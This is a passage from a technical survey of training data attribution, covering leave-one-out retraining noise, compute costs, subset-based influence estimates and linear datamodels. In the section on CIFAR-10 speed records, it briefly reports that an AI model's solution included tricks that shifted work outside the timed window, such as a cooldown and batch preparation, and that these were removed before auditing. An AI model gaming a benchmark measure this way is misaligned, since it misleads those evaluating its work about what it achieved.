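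A standard error that is too small makes noise look like an effect. If the two arms were independent and the five checkpoints of each run were identical, a deletion with no effect would get a p-value below 0.05 about 90% of the time. The average p-value would be about 0.04, which is close to the 0.025 for MNIST. Nguyen and colleagues used all five checkpoints because they found that p-values fell as they added more, but under this formula p-values would fall even if the extra checkpoints were exact copies.

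Another error, in the opposite direction, makes the test overstate the uncertainty. Both arms use the same initial weights, so some of the noise cancels when one average is subtracted from the other. This noise doesn't cancel in most of the 2,500 differences, because they combine checkpoints from different runs. The p-values for CIFAR-10 average 0.692, so the error must have mattered there. A correct test would give an average of 0.5 if deletions had no effect, and real effects would only lower it.

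Because there are errors in both directions, neither the low nor the high p-values can be taken literally. A better analysis would average the five checkpoints within each run, subtract the average for the matching run in the other arm, and test whether the mean of the ten differences is zero. The broader finding, that noise in one run is often larger than the effect of one example, doesn't depend on the p-values, and other experiments support it.

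### A search that found nothing on MNIST

Carlini, Erlingsson and Papernot (2019), in *Distribution Density, Tails, and Outliers in Machine Learning*, tested whether leaving out a single MNIST training image changes a model's predictions. They trained many models, each without one of the training images, until the models classified all their training images correctly. They found no statistically significant difference between the models' predictions on any test image. They don't report the number of runs or the statistical test, so one can't tell how large an effect they might have missed.

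Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, replied that some MNIST training images do have a large effect on particular test images. They found these pairs by training models on random subsets of the data. In their view, the earlier result confirms that finding such pairs by direct deletion, with statistical significance, would take too much computation even on MNIST.

Feldman and Zhang measured the share of runs that classify an image correctly. Estimating one example's effect on that share with a standard error of σ takes on the order of 1/σ² runs, so estimating the effects of all n examples takes on the order of n/σ². For 50,000 examples and a standard error below 0.1, they put the total in the millions. The formula gives a similar total. Each run scores either 0 or 1, so the standard deviation is at most 0.5, and 25 deletion runs give a standard error of at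 most 0.1 for one share. Repeating this for 50,000 examples takes 1.25 million runs.

Searching for which training images affect which test images is much harder than checking one suspected pair. Feldman and Zhang counted an effect as large if it changed the share of runs that classified the test image correctly by at least 0.15. If the models get the test image right about half the time, checking a suspected pair takes about 90 runs with the training image and 90 without it for an effect of 0.15 to equal two standard errors.

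MNIST has 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images, which make 600 million training-test pairs. Searching all of them with a threshold of two standard errors would produce millions of false alarms. To make even one false alarm unlikely, the threshold has to be about 6.5 standard errors. An effect of 0.15 reaches that threshold with about 940 runs per arm, and testing every training image this way takes more than 50 million runs.

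So the reply is convincing about how much computation is needed. It is less conclusive about the effects themselves, because Feldman and Zhang trained each model on a random 70% of the images. An unusual 4 may matter more when some of the other unusual 4s are missing, so deleting it from the full set could have a smaller effect than they measured.

### Can leave-one-out effects serve as a standard?

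Researchers often judge a fast attribution method by comparing its scores with measured leave-one-out effects. K and Søgaard (2021), in *Revisiting Methods for Finding Influential Examples*, argue that the measured effects are too unstable for this. They used 1,000 MNIST images of the digits 0 and 1, and about 800 images of the handwritten letters A and B from the CoMNIST collection. For each of 200 test images, they measured the effect of deleting each training image, using the same initial weights for the runs with and without it. They then repeated the measurements with different initial weights to see whether the same training images were important.

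The two sets of effects mostly didn't agree. The correlation between them was 0.043 on MNIST and 0.008 on CoMNIST. The top tenth of training images in one set shared 18.8% of its members with the top tenth in the other on MNIST and 11.6% on CoMNIST, where chance alone would give 10%. Changing only the order of the data, or only the batch size, gave correlations below 0.15. Using the same initial weights for the runs with and without an example may have made each measurement more precise for those weights, but the results didn't carry over to other initial weights.

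K and Søgaard also averaged the effects measured in each of two separate groups of 20 models and compared the two averages. On MNIST the correlation rose from 0.238 for single models to 0.595, although the rank correlation reached only 0.130. On CoMNIST averaging made no visible difference, with a correlation of 0.004 before and 0.007 after.

How much averaging should help can be worked out. Suppose that each measured effect is the true average effect plus independent noise. If two single-run measurements have a correlation of r across training examples, two averages of R runs have a correlation of

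Rr / (1 + (R − 1)r)

With r = 0.004 and 20 runs, this is only 0.07. To reach 0.9, each average would need about 2,200 runs. A correlation as small as 0.004 is also hard to distinguish from zero, so the true requirement could be far higher. The CoMNIST result is therefore equally consistent with stable effects that are very small and with no stable effects, and 20 models are too few to tell which is true.

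*Distributional Training Data Attribution* takes the more optimistic view that leave-one-out is "not broken, just noisy". Its experiment on the strength of concrete, described earlier, was meant to show this. For each of four deleted examples, the researchers trained 500 models and recorded the output for one query. They compared these outputs with predictions from *unrolled differentiation*, a method that follows the effect of an example's weight through every step of training. The correlation was nearly 0.9 only after averaging, and was close to zero across individual models.

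This is a useful small demonstration, but with only four deletions, a high correlation can easily occur by chance. Two unrelated sets of four normally distributed numbers have a correlation of 0.9 or more one time in twenty. The *LoRIF* experiment is better evidence that averaging recovers a real signal, because it covered 50 deletions and its average rank correlation was about 0.4, whereas pure noise would have given a value near zero.

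K and Søgaard are right that the result of one matched pair of runs is a poor standard for judging attribution methods. The average effect over many pairs may still be a good one, but measuring it takes many training runs. Anyone who uses it should report how well two independent sets of runs agree, because that agreement limits how well even a perfect attribution method could score. The later section on testing attribution methods covers how to correct for this limit.

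More runs do not address two of K and Søgaard's other objections. One is the problem of the duplicate photographs in the first section, where deleting either of two similar examples changes little. The other is that removing an example changes every later state of the model, and so changes how it learns from all the other examples. A leave-one-out effect includes these indirect consequences. It should include them if the question is what would have happened without the example, but they make it the wrong quantity for dividing the credit for a prediction among the training examples.

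As an alternative standard, K and Søgaard propose planting examples whose influence is known. They added a small mark to 100 images of a 0, relabeled them as 1, and checked whether attribution methods traced the model's errors on marked test images to these 100 images. This test takes much less compute than mass retraining and has a clear right answer. But the 100 images share a mark and act together, so a method that finds them may still be bad at finding one ordinary image with a small effect.

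### Fixing the seed instead

An experimenter could avoid retraining noise by fixing every random choice and studying one model. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* gives a reason why methods that take little compute may be bad at predicting how a deletion changes that model. Influence functions and unrolled differentiation both predict a small shift from the weights that training reached. If a deletion sends the new run to a different region of low loss, as the results of Kwok and colleagues suggest it can, the prediction for that run may be badly wrong, though the same method may still predict the average over many runs well.

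The study tested this by removing harmful images from CIFAR-10. The experimenters trained a vision transformer with 10 seeds and used influence functions to score every training image. In one condition, they removed the 5,000 images that scored as most harmful to each seed's own model. In the other, they removed the 5,000 that scored as most harmful on average across the 10 models. They then retrained with the same seeds. Both conditions gave higher test accuracy than the full training set, and using the averaged scores gave the larger improvement.

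If scores from one model were a good guide to what would happen on retraining with that model's seed, they should have outperformed the average of 10 sets of scores. The result fits the claim that influence functions predict average behaviour better than the behaviour of a single run, but it may have a simpler explanation, which is that averaging removes errors in the scores themselves. To tell these explanations apart, one could score each image several times for the same seed, if the scoring method is itself random, or compare each kind of score directly with the effects of retraining.

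### Comparing whole distributions of outcomes

An average can hide a change in the spread. Suppose that four runs with an example give readouts of 1.8, 1.9, 2.1 and 2.2, and four runs without it give 1.0, 1.5, 2.5 and 3.0. Both averages are 2.0, so the estimated leave-one-out effect is zero. Yet the example seems to have made training much more predictable. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* proposes comparing the full distributions of readouts with and without the example, and defines three ways to do so:

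- *Mean influence* is the average with the example minus the average without it. This is the leave-one-out effect with its sign reversed.
- *Variance increase influence* is the variance without the example minus the variance with it. In the example above, the variances of the four values are 0.625 and 0.025, so the increase is 0.6.
- *Wasserstein influence* measures how far one distribution has to move to become the other. For two equally large sets of readouts, one sorts both, pairs them in order, squares the gaps, averages the squares and takes the square root. The gaps here are 0.8, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.8, which gives about 0.63.

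Wasserstein influence responds to a change in the distribution's average, spread or shape, but it has no sign, so it doesn't distinguish helpful examples from harmful ones.

The most influential training point can depend on whether influence means a change in the average prediction or in the whole distribution of predictions across runs. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* reports an experiment on synthetic data with one input and one output in which deleting one training point shifted the average prediction at a chosen input the most. Deleting a different point moved the average only modestly but made the predictions vary much more from run to run, and this point had the largest Wasserstein influence. The study also used influence functions on MNIST to choose examples whose removal should reduce the variance while barely changing the average, and retraining without them confirmed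 both effects.

The experimenters also retrained networks on random subsets of the data and ranked the subsets by each kind of influence. For the concrete data, 47% of the subsets in the top tenth by change in the average were also in the top tenth by Wasserstein influence, but only 8% were in the top tenth by change in variance. On MNIST, the figures were 54% and 11%. Chance alone would give about 10%. The experimenters conclude that the rankings contain different information. They may be right, but noise in the estimated variances would also push the overlap towards 10%, so the low figures alone don't show that changes in variance are both real and unrelated to changes in the average.

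Changes in spread take many runs to measure. If the readouts are roughly normal with variance s², and each arm has R independently seeded runs, the difference between the two estimated variances has a standard error of about 2s²/√R. Detecting a 10% change in variance at two standard errors then takes 1,600 runs per arm. Estimated Wasserstein influence is almost always above zero even when deletion has no effect, because two finite samples from the same distribution almost never match exactly. The experimenter can measure this baseline by comparing two separate sets of full-data runs, each the same size as the set of deletion runs.

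## What the experiments cost in training runs and computing time

If every random choice and rounding error were held fixed, an experimenter could measure all the leave-one-out effects for n examples in n + 1 runs, with one run on the full data and one for each example left out. For the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, that is 50,001 runs. These runs would measure the effects for one particular model, and measuring average effects over seeds takes many more.

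The same full-data runs can serve as the comparison for every deletion, so it is worth doing a lot of them. With M full-data runs and R runs for each deletion, the standard error of one effect is s√(1/R + 1/M), where s is again the standard deviation between runs. When M is much larger than R, this is close to s/√R. A standard error of σ then takes R = s²/σ² runs per example, and the whole training set takes about

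total runs ≈ n·s²/σ²

With s = 1 and σ = 0.1, each example needs 100 runs, so CIFAR-10 needs 5 million. Feldman and Zhang's estimate of n/σ² is the same formula without s. Setting s to 0.5 in the full formula gives the 1.25 million runs in the previous section.

### From runs to days

In *Datamodels*, Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022) trained small image classifiers on random halves of CIFAR-10. Each took 17 seconds to train on one A100, an Nvidia data-centre graphics processor, and a machine with eight A100s trained 40,000 a day. At that speed, 5 million runs would take 125 days.

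A deletion run uses all the images but one, so it takes about twice as long as a run on half of them. FFCV's *Training CIFAR-10 in 36 seconds on a single A100*, a tutorial for software that loads training data quickly, trains the same kind of network on the full dataset to 92.6% accuracy in 36 seconds. At that speed, 5 million runs would take about 260 days on eight A100s.

Faster training code has since cut this considerably. *94% on CIFAR-10 in 3.29 Seconds on a Single GPU* (Jordan, 2024) gave a procedure 11 times faster than FFCV's and more accurate. According to Fulcrum's *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming*, later work cut the time needed to reach 94% accuracy to 2.59 and then 1.98 seconds, and the AI model Claude Fable 5 reduced it to 1.828 seconds. Fable's main change was to begin training on shrunken images, which take less computation, and switch to full-sized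 ones later.

Fulcrum had to remove several tricks from Fable's solution before timing it. One let the processor cool for 60 seconds before timing began, which saved about 9 milliseconds of timed training. Another prepared the training batches before timing began. This untimed work also takes up an experimenter's time, so the relevant figure is the audited 1.828 seconds.

Times on eight A100s, with s = 1, are:

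| CIFAR-10 experiment | Runs | At 36 s per run | At 1.828 s per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete each image once, all randomness fixed | 50,001 | 2.6 days | 3.2 hours |
| Delete each image, σ = 0.1 | 5 million | 260 days | 13 days |
| Delete each image, σ = 0.01 | 500 million | 71 years | 3.6 years |
| Delete 50 chosen images, σ = 0.1 | 5,000 | 6.3 hours | 19 minutes |

A well-funded laboratory could manage thirteen days of computing. But the results would describe networks that train for a few seconds, and an image's effect may be different in a network that trains for longer and has more time to memorise it. Higher accuracy also takes more computing time. Jordan's procedures took 10.4 seconds to reach 95% and 46.3 seconds to reach 96%, which is 14 times as long as it took to reach 94%.

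### Smaller datasets, fewer deletions and fine-tuning

A smaller dataset takes less computing time because there are fewer examples to delete and each run is shorter. With a fixed number of epochs, the total time is proportional to the square of the number of examples, so an experiment on 5,000 images takes a hundredth as long as one on 50,000. But an unusual image may matter much more among 5,000 images than among 50,000, where other images can take its place.

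In their paper on *dattri*, a software library for attribution methods, Deng, Li and colleagues (2024) deleted each of 5,000 MNIST images in turn and retrained a logistic regression model and a small neural network without it. Every attribution method they tested predicted the effects better than chance for logistic regression, but none did well for the network. They retrained each model only once per deletion, so retraining noise alone could explain the poor results for the network.

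An experimenter can also keep the full training set and delete only a few examples, as the *LoRIF* experiment did with 50 of its 1,024 passages. A random sample is enough to estimate how large effects typically are, or to compare two attribution methods. But it will probably miss the most influential example, since a random 50 of 1,024 passages would include it only about 5% of the time.

To study *fine-tuning*, a shorter stage of training that adapts an already trained model to a particular task, the experimenter can start every run from the same pretrained weights and repeat only that stage. The results then don't measure the effect of the pretraining data. The starting weights must also come from training that never included the deleted examples. Feldman and Zhang tried a shortcut that broke this rule. They trained a network once on all of CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes,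 and then retrained only its last layer on each random subset. This took far less computing time, but it failed completely to detect memorized examples and gave much worse estimates of influence, because the earlier layers had already learned from every image.

### Using models that someone else has trained

Ilyas and colleagues published the predictions of about four million networks, 3.15 million of them trained on parts of CIFAR-10 and the rest on satellite images. Anyone can now analyse these predictions on an ordinary computer without repeating the training. If training time is proportional to the size of the subset, training the CIFAR-10 networks alone would take about 44 days on eight A100s.

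The *dattri* library provides the 5,000 deletion models for each of its two MNIST experiments. For each of six combinations of model and dataset, it also provides 100 models, each trained on a random half of the data. One of these combinations is a language model with 10.7 million *parameters* (weights) trained on Shakespeare.

Reusing published models or predictions means accepting someone else's choice of training procedure, deletions and number of seeds. Predictions are more restrictive than models because they cover only the queries that the original researchers ran. Each of the four million networks trained on at most three quarters of the data, so there is no full-data run to compare with a single deletion. The next section explains how to estimate the effects of single examples from such subsets.

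### Can a small model stand in for a large one?

If the same data help and hurt small and large models, an experimenter can run the deletion experiments on a small one. Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025), in *Small-to-Large Generalization*, tested this with language models of 40 million to 760 million parameters. They trained models of each size on ten text collections and compared their losses on six test sets.

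The losses of models with 57 million parameters generally correlated strongly with those of the largest models, even though the small models used 175 times less computation. Models with 40 million parameters, which used 370 times less, still tracked the largest models well on four test sets, but less well on SQuAD and TriviaQA, two sets of questions. A small model can stand in for a large one without being good at the task. On HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a passage, small models did no better than guessing, but their losses tracked those of the large model.

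This is good evidence about whole text collections, but the ten collections differed from one another far more than a training set changes when one passage is removed, and two models' results can match on large differences without matching on small ones.

Khaddaj and colleagues' experiments with images come closer to measuring the effects of single examples. They used TRAK, a gradient-based attribution method, to score each training image with networks of various sizes. They then retrained the largest network on random subsets of the images and tested how well the scores predicted its loss, using the *linear datamodeling score* (LDS), the rank correlation between predicted and actual losses. On ImageNet, the LDS was 0.21 with scores from the largest network and 0.19 with scores from a network 1,000 times smaller. On CIFAR-10, the LDS fell sharply only with scores from networks more than 1,000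 times smaller than the largest.

A small network was almost as good as the large one for computing TRAK scores. But an LDS of 0.21 is low, partly because of retraining noise and partly because the scores are imperfect. Deleting examples could still affect the two networks differently in ways that TRAK misses. Checking this would require retraining both networks without the same examples and averaging over many seeds, which includes the large-network training runs that the small network was supposed to replace.

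*DataDecide* (Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) measured how often small models can be used to predict which of two text collections is better for training a larger model. The experiment used 1,050 language models, one for each combination of 25 collections, 14 sizes of up to 1 billion parameters, and three random seeds. Comparing models with 150 million parameters correctly predicted which collection was better at 1 billion parameters in about 80% of pairs, against 50% for guessing. Each smaller model took only about 2% as much computation to train as a 1-billion-parameter model, because the amount of training text grew in proportion to the number of parameters. At very small scales, recording the probability of the right answer often gave better predictions than recording whether the model answered correctly, for much the same reason that the margin is usually a better readout than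 correctness.

The learning rate can also affect how well small models predict which training data will work best for a larger one. *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compared how small models and a larger model ranked 23 text collections, with the larger model's settings tuned separately for each collection. When the small models used ordinary learning rates, the rank correlation with the larger model was below 0.75. With learning rates below 0.0001, it rose above 0.92 for all three kinds of small model.

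They explain this with an approximation for a single training step with learning rate η:

change in test loss ≈ −η·a + η²·c/2

Here a is larger when the step points more closely in the direction that lowers the test loss, and c is the curvature along the step. Suppose one collection has a = 2 and c = 30, and another has a = 1.5 and c = 10. With η = 0.01, the first lowers the loss by 0.0185 and the second by 0.0145, so the first looks better. With η = 0.1, the first lowers it by 0.05 and the second by 0.10, so the second looks better.

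Deleting one example should hardly change the best learning rate, so this problem mainly affects large deletions. The remedy, a tiny learning rate, may not suit studies of single examples, because a model trained that way is unlikely to memorise a passage it sees once.

### How far retraining has reached with language models

Min, Chen and Li (2026) tested GRASP, their attribution method for pretraining data, by retraining a 50-million-parameter language model on subsets of a 10-billion-token pool of web text. They kept the model small because each test required retraining on every subset. For SciQ, a set of science questions, they used 50 subsets and later retrained on 30 of them with three seeds. The rank correlation between GRASP's predictions and the measured results was 0.424 in the original test and averaged 0.414 in the repeat, so the result doesn't depend on a lucky choice of seed.

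These subsets differed by far more than one document. In a separate test, Min and colleagues varied the share of the data they kept from 20% to 99%. Even the smallest deletion, 1%, would be about 100 million tokens. GRASP's correlation fell from 0.516 when they kept 20% to 0.210 when they kept 99%. They attribute the drop to interactions between examples, which GRASP takes into account and which matter less in small deletions. Retraining noise is another likely cause, since smaller deletions leave smaller differences to detect. Min and colleagues also trained models with 1 billion parameters to test whether GRASP selects good training data, but not to measure deletion effects.

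Other experiments with models of 1 billion parameters have deleted whole sources. Magnusson and colleagues trained models on Dolma 1.7, a collection of 2.3 trillion tokens, and on versions of it without code, without both mathematics and code, without Reddit, or without Flan, a collection of tasks with instructions. Six of the 23 collections used by Wang, Wu and colleagues were versions of the Pile with one source missing. Their project took more than 20,000 training runs, including runs with small models and runs for tuning.

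*A Survey of Data Attribution* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) treats attribution to whole domains as a separate problem from attribution to single examples. Dividing a source's effect by its number of documents doesn't give the effect of each document, because some documents may help while others hurt, and near-copies can replace one another. The source experiments also measure the effect of replacing the deleted text. Magnusson and colleagues gave every model of a given size the same amount of text, so a model without Reddit was trained on more text from every other source.

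Even the largest models trained on only 100 billion tokens, about 4% of Dolma 1.7, so deleting a random document from the collection would usually have changed nothing.

Suppose an experimenter deleted one document from the 100 billion tokens used to train a model with 1 billion parameters. Magnusson and colleagues count six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, so retraining the model would take 6 × 10²⁰ operations. An A100 GPU can do at most about 3 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. If training achieves 40% of that, one run takes nearly two months on one A100. Measuring the document's effect with a standard error of a tenth of the run-to-run standard deviation would take 100 such runs, or about 15 years on one A100, not counting the runs on the full data. A document of 1,000 tokens is one part in 100 million of the training text, so its effect would probably still be too small to detect.

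## Estimating every example's effect from models trained on random subsets

If each training run leaves out a random 30% of the training set instead of a single example, it provides information about every example rather than just the one left out. The experimenter trains a few thousand models this way and, for each example, compares the models that trained on it with those that didn't.

Suppose a training set has four images, A to D, and the experimenter trains one model on each of the six possible pairs. The margins on a query are:

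| A, B | A, C | A, D | B, C | B, D | C, D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |

The three models trained on A have an average margin of 2 and the other three average 0, so A seems to raise the margin by 2. The same six runs also give estimates for B, C and D.

Feldman and Zhang turned this idea into an estimator for image classifiers:

1. Draw t random subsets, each containing the same share of the training set. This share is the *subset fraction*, written α.
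2. Train one model on each subset.
3. Record whether each model classifies each test image and each training image correctly.
4. For every training image i and every query q, compute

influence of i on q = (share of models trained on i that get q right) − (share of models not trained on i that get q right)

When the query is image i itself, the result is the image's *memorization score*. The subtraction is in the opposite order from the one in the leave-one-out effect, so a positive influence means the image helps.

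### The error bound

Feldman and Zhang prove that the expected squared error of each estimate is at most

1/(pt) + 1/((1 − p)t) + ½e^(−pt/16)

where p is the smaller of α and 1 − α. The proof starts from the fact that an average of differences equals a difference of averages. The experimenter therefore doesn't need two models whose subsets differ only by image i, and can average the two groups of models separately.

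The proof covers a version that takes the models trained on i from one half of the t runs. About αt/2 of the runs in that half will include i. The average of k runs, each scoring 0 or 1, has a variance of at most 1/(4k). If at least αt/4 runs include i, which is half the expected number, the variance is therefore at most 1/(αt). The chance that fewer do is at most e^(−αt/16). The same argument for the models without i gives 1/((1 − α)t), and the last term of the bound covers the cases where too few runs include or exclude i.

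For MNIST and CIFAR-100, Feldman and Zhang trained 4,000 models on 70% subsets, so p is 0.3. The first two terms, 1/1200 and 1/2800, add up to 0.00119, and the third is about 10⁻³³. The standard deviation is therefore at most √0.00119, or about 0.035.

The real error is smaller. In the proof, the models without i train on subsets with one image fewer, and the four-image example shows why. Its margins are sums of 2 for A, 1 for B, 0 for C and −1 for D, so adding B always raises the margin by 1. Yet comparing the models with and without B gives only 0.67, because the models without B have an extra one of the other images in its place. With 35,000 images in each subset, one extra image makes no practical difference. Feldman and Zhang therefore used subsets of a single size, which allows every run to count in one average or the other. About 2,800 models trained on a given image and 1,200 didn't,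 and the standard deviation is at most

√(¼ × (1/2800 + 1/1200)) ≈ 0.017

It is even smaller for a test image that nearly every model gets right. Reaching 0.017 by deleting one image at a time would take about 840 runs for each of the 50,000 images, or 42 million runs in total, instead of 4,000.

The number of runs needed for a given precision is proportional to 1/(α(1 − α)), which is lowest at α = 0.5. Subsets of 70% need 19% more runs than half-size subsets, subsets of 90% need 2.8 times as many, and subsets of 99% need 25 times as many, because so few models are trained without a given image. Feldman and Zhang chose 70% as a compromise between limiting the number of runs and staying close to the full training set.

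Even so, the experiment was large. For ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes, they trained 2,000 models. Each took about 50 hours on eight graphics processors, so training them all on a single eight-processor machine would take more than 11 years.

### Memorization scores

About 32% of ImageNet's training images had a memorization score of at least 0.3. Images that scored near 0 looked typical of their class, while those near 1 were unusual, ambiguous or mislabeled.

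These networks classify nearly all of their own training images correctly, so the first share in the subtraction is close to 1, and an image's score is roughly how often models that never trained on it get it wrong. A correctly labeled photograph of a rare kind of bobsled and a mislabeled photograph can therefore have the same score. The score alone doesn't show whether memorizing an image is useful, although deleting highly memorized images lowers test accuracy more than deleting the same number at random.

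Chance had little effect on the scores, which were almost identical for two separate sets of 2,000 CIFAR-100 models. The scores also largely matched across different network designs with similar accuracy.

### Finding the pairs with large influence

Feldman and Zhang next looked for training images that strongly influenced a particular test image. They selected a pair if both images belonged to the same class, the training image had a memorization score of at least 0.25, and its influence on the test image was at least 0.15.

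The second threshold matters more because it applies to so many pairs. On CIFAR-100, 18,099 training images passed the first threshold. Pairing each with the 100 test images in its class gives about 1.8 million candidate pairs. If the standard deviation were 0.017 for all of them, an influence threshold of 0.05 would let through about 3,400 pairs with no real effect, more than three times as many pairs as Feldman and Zhang reported. A threshold of 0.15 is almost nine standard deviations, so noise alone should produce no false positives. ImageNet has more than 20 million candidate pairs and half as many models, but 0.15 is still about six standard deviations.

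A pair with a true influence of 0.13 will still pass the threshold about one time in eight, and its estimate will then be too high. To check how much this matters, Feldman and Zhang ran the selection on CIFAR-100 twice, with 2,000 new models each time. The two runs selected 1,095 and 1,062 pairs, and about 82% of the pairs in each set were also in the other. The rest were probably real effects close to the threshold. Agreement was clearly worse with a threshold around 0.1.

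| Dataset | Pairs | Test images in these pairs | Share of test set | Test images with only one such training image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 35 | 33 | 0.33% | 31 |
| CIFAR-100 | 1,015 | 888 | 8.88% | 774 |
| ImageNet | 1,641 | 1,462 | 2.92% | 1,298 |

Most of the pairs look alike to a human. Pairs with influences above 0.4 were almost always near-duplicates or photographs taken in the same session. More than 80% of the pairs had influences below 0.4, and these were usually similar pictures from different sources.

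For 1,298 ImageNet test images, exactly one training image passed the threshold. This is good evidence that some predictions depend strongly on one example. It is less informative about the other 97% of the test set, because a test image that depends on ten training images with an influence of 0.1 each wouldn't appear in the table.

### Linear datamodels

Comparing two averages works for one image but not for a group. Hammoudeh and Lowd point out that the share of subsets that lack a whole group shrinks geometrically with the size of the group. When each subset contains 70% of the training images, only six subsets in a million lack all of ten given images, so almost certainly none of 4,000 models will have been trained on such a subset. To predict the effect of removing all ten, the experimenter needs a formula that combines the effects of single examples.

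Ilyas and colleagues call such a formula a *datamodel*. It describes each training subset by a list of zeros and ones, with xᵢ = 1 if the subset contains example i and xᵢ = 0 if it doesn't. A linear datamodel then predicts the margin on one query as

predicted margin = θ₀ + θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂ + … + θₙxₙ

The formula uses only whether each example was present in the subset. Suppose θ₀ = 0.5 and the weights of three images are 1.2, 0.3 and −0.4. For a subset with the first and third images, the predicted margin is 0.5 + 1.2 − 0.4 = 1.3. Removing the first image lowers it to 0.1.

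Fitting the weights is an ordinary regression problem in which each trained model supplies one data point. Ilyas and colleagues trained 300,000 small networks on random halves of CIFAR-10 and recorded every network's margin on every image. They used the margin instead of correctness partly because least squares isn't designed for outcomes that can only be 0 or 1. They used the same networks for all the queries but fit a separate regression with 50,000 weights for each query.

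They chose the weights that minimise

average squared error + λ(|θ₁| + |θ₂| + … + |θₙ|)

This method, called lasso, sets many weights to exactly zero, which makes sense if a prediction depends on relatively few training images. The strength of the penalty, λ, was chosen by testing predictions on networks left out of the fit. With no penalty (λ = 0), a datamodel fitted to 300,000 networks predicted new results worse than one fitted to 10,000 networks with the best λ, because the regression adjusts its 50,000 weights to fit the retraining noise.

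To test the datamodels, Ilyas and colleagues drew new random halves of the training set, trained 100 networks on each, and averaged the margins. The correlation between predicted and averaged margins was above 0.99. A weighted sum can therefore predict the outcome of training remarkably well, but two details make the correlation higher than it would be in typical use. First, it pools many test images, and some of it arises because some images are easier than others whatever the subset, although three randomly chosen test images did show the same linear relationship individually. Second, averaging 100 networks removes most of the retraining noise, so the prediction for any single network is much less exact.

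When the query was a training image, they fitted the datamodel only to networks that hadn't trained on it. Otherwise the image's effect on itself could have dominated the formula.

### How datamodel weights relate to single-example effects

Without the penalty, and with unlimited runs, a datamodel weight is the average change in the readout when example i joins a random subset. In *Understanding Influence Functions and Datamodels via Harmonic Analysis*, Saunshi, Gupta and colleagues (2022) proved this for any subset fraction. Feldman and Zhang's estimator measures the same average effect with correctness as the readout, but estimates it differently.

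The lasso penalty changes this because, as Saunshi and colleagues show, with unlimited runs it moves every weight towards zero by the same amount, stopping at zero. If that amount is 0.05, true average effects of 0.50 and 0.03 become weights of 0.45 and 0. A zero weight therefore doesn't show that an example has no effect. The bias is worth accepting for predicting margins, but not for measuring one example's effect.

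Ilyas and colleagues found that Feldman and Zhang's influence estimates predicted the outputs of new models much less accurately than datamodels did. They examined three likely reasons: the estimates were computed without lasso, from fewer models, and from whether each prediction was correct instead of from its margin.

### Why a weighted sum works at all

A linear formula leaves out *interactions*, where the effect of one example depends on whether another is present, and these may not be small. Saunshi and colleagues offer an explanation for why margins fit a linear formula better than probabilities do. In their simplified case, a query depends on a set of similar training images, and the probability of a correct answer rises along an S-shaped curve as more of them are added to the training set.

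Suppose there are ten such images, the log-odds of the correct class are −4 without any of them, and each image adds 1. The fifth image raises the log-odds from 0 to 1 and the probability from 0.50 to 0.73. The tenth raises the log-odds from 5 to 6, but the probability only from 0.993 to 0.998. A linear formula fits the log-odds perfectly because each image always adds the same amount, but an image's effect on the probability varies from 0.004 to 0.23 depending on how many others are present.

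Saunshi and colleagues also found a way to measure interactions without fitting a datamodel. They train models on pairs of subsets that overlap by a controlled amount, multiply the two readouts and average the products over many pairs. Let ρ be 0 for two independently drawn subsets and 1 for two identical ones. The average product is then

B₀ + B₁ρ + B₂ρ² + B₃ρ³ + …

B₀ is the square of the average readout. B₁ is the variance from the separate effects of single examples, B₂ is the variance from interactions between two examples, and so on. Without interactions, the graph against ρ is a straight line, so any upward curve shows that examples interact. The number of runs needed doesn't depend on the size of the training set.

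For almost half of 1,000 test examples, interactions accounted for less than 10% of the total. But the total includes B₀, which makes the result less impressive. If the margin on a query averages 5 with a standard deviation of 0.5, interactions could cause all of the variation and still make up only 1% of the total. This may partly explain why Saunshi and colleagues found the best fits for queries that models get confidently right or confidently wrong, since those margins are far from zero and B₀ is therefore large.

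More flexible formulas can predict more accurately than a weighted sum. *Efficient Estimation of Kernel Surrogate Models for Task Attribution* (2026) compared linear datamodels with kernel models, which base a prediction on the results for similar subsets. The kernel models had lower error when fitted to either 20% or 80% of the available runs.

*Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) divided the training data into ten groups and obtained the result for all 1,024 combinations of groups. This gave exact attribution scores against which to check several formulas. A tensor network, which can represent interactions between groups, had the lowest error on a task of recognising human activities. On a task that used the internal representations of the language model Qwen, it again did better than the linear formula, but a kernel model did best. These results show that interactions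 matter among ten groups of data. However, 50,000 separate examples form 1.25 billion pairs, too many to estimate individually, which is a practical reason to keep using a linear formula.

### The effect depends on the subset fraction

Feldman and Zhang consider their estimates essentially as accurate as true leave-one-out effects. That is a fair description of the noise, but an image's average effect in training sets missing 30% of the data can differ greatly from its effect in the full set.

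Suppose k training images are interchangeable, so that models classify the query correctly if at least one of them is present and incorrectly otherwise. Adding one of these images to a subset matters only if the subset has none of the others. In a large training set, the probability of that is (1 − α)^(k−1), which is also the image's influence:

| Interchangeable images | α = 0.1 | α = 0.5 | α = 0.7 | Full training set |
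|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.66 | 0.06 | 0.008 | 0 |
| 20 | 0.14 | below 0.001 | below 0.001 | 0 |

When each model is trained on a random 70% of the examples, each of two interchangeable images has an influence of 0.3. Both would pass Feldman and Zhang's threshold, although deleting only one of them from the full set would change nothing. Such pairs can't explain most of their ImageNet results, because each pair would give a test image two influential training images, and 1,298 of the 1,462 test images had only one.

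They also retrained on almost the full CIFAR-100 training set, deleting only the training images in the selected pairs. Accuracy on the 888 affected test images fell from 72.1% to 45.4%, so the selected images clearly matter outside the random subsets too. But because this experiment deleted them all at once, it doesn't measure the leave-one-out effect of any one of them.

Subsets can also make an effect look too small. If a query needs two particular images together, adding one helps only when the other is present. Each image's influence is then α, which is 0.1 in 10% subsets and 1 in the full training set.

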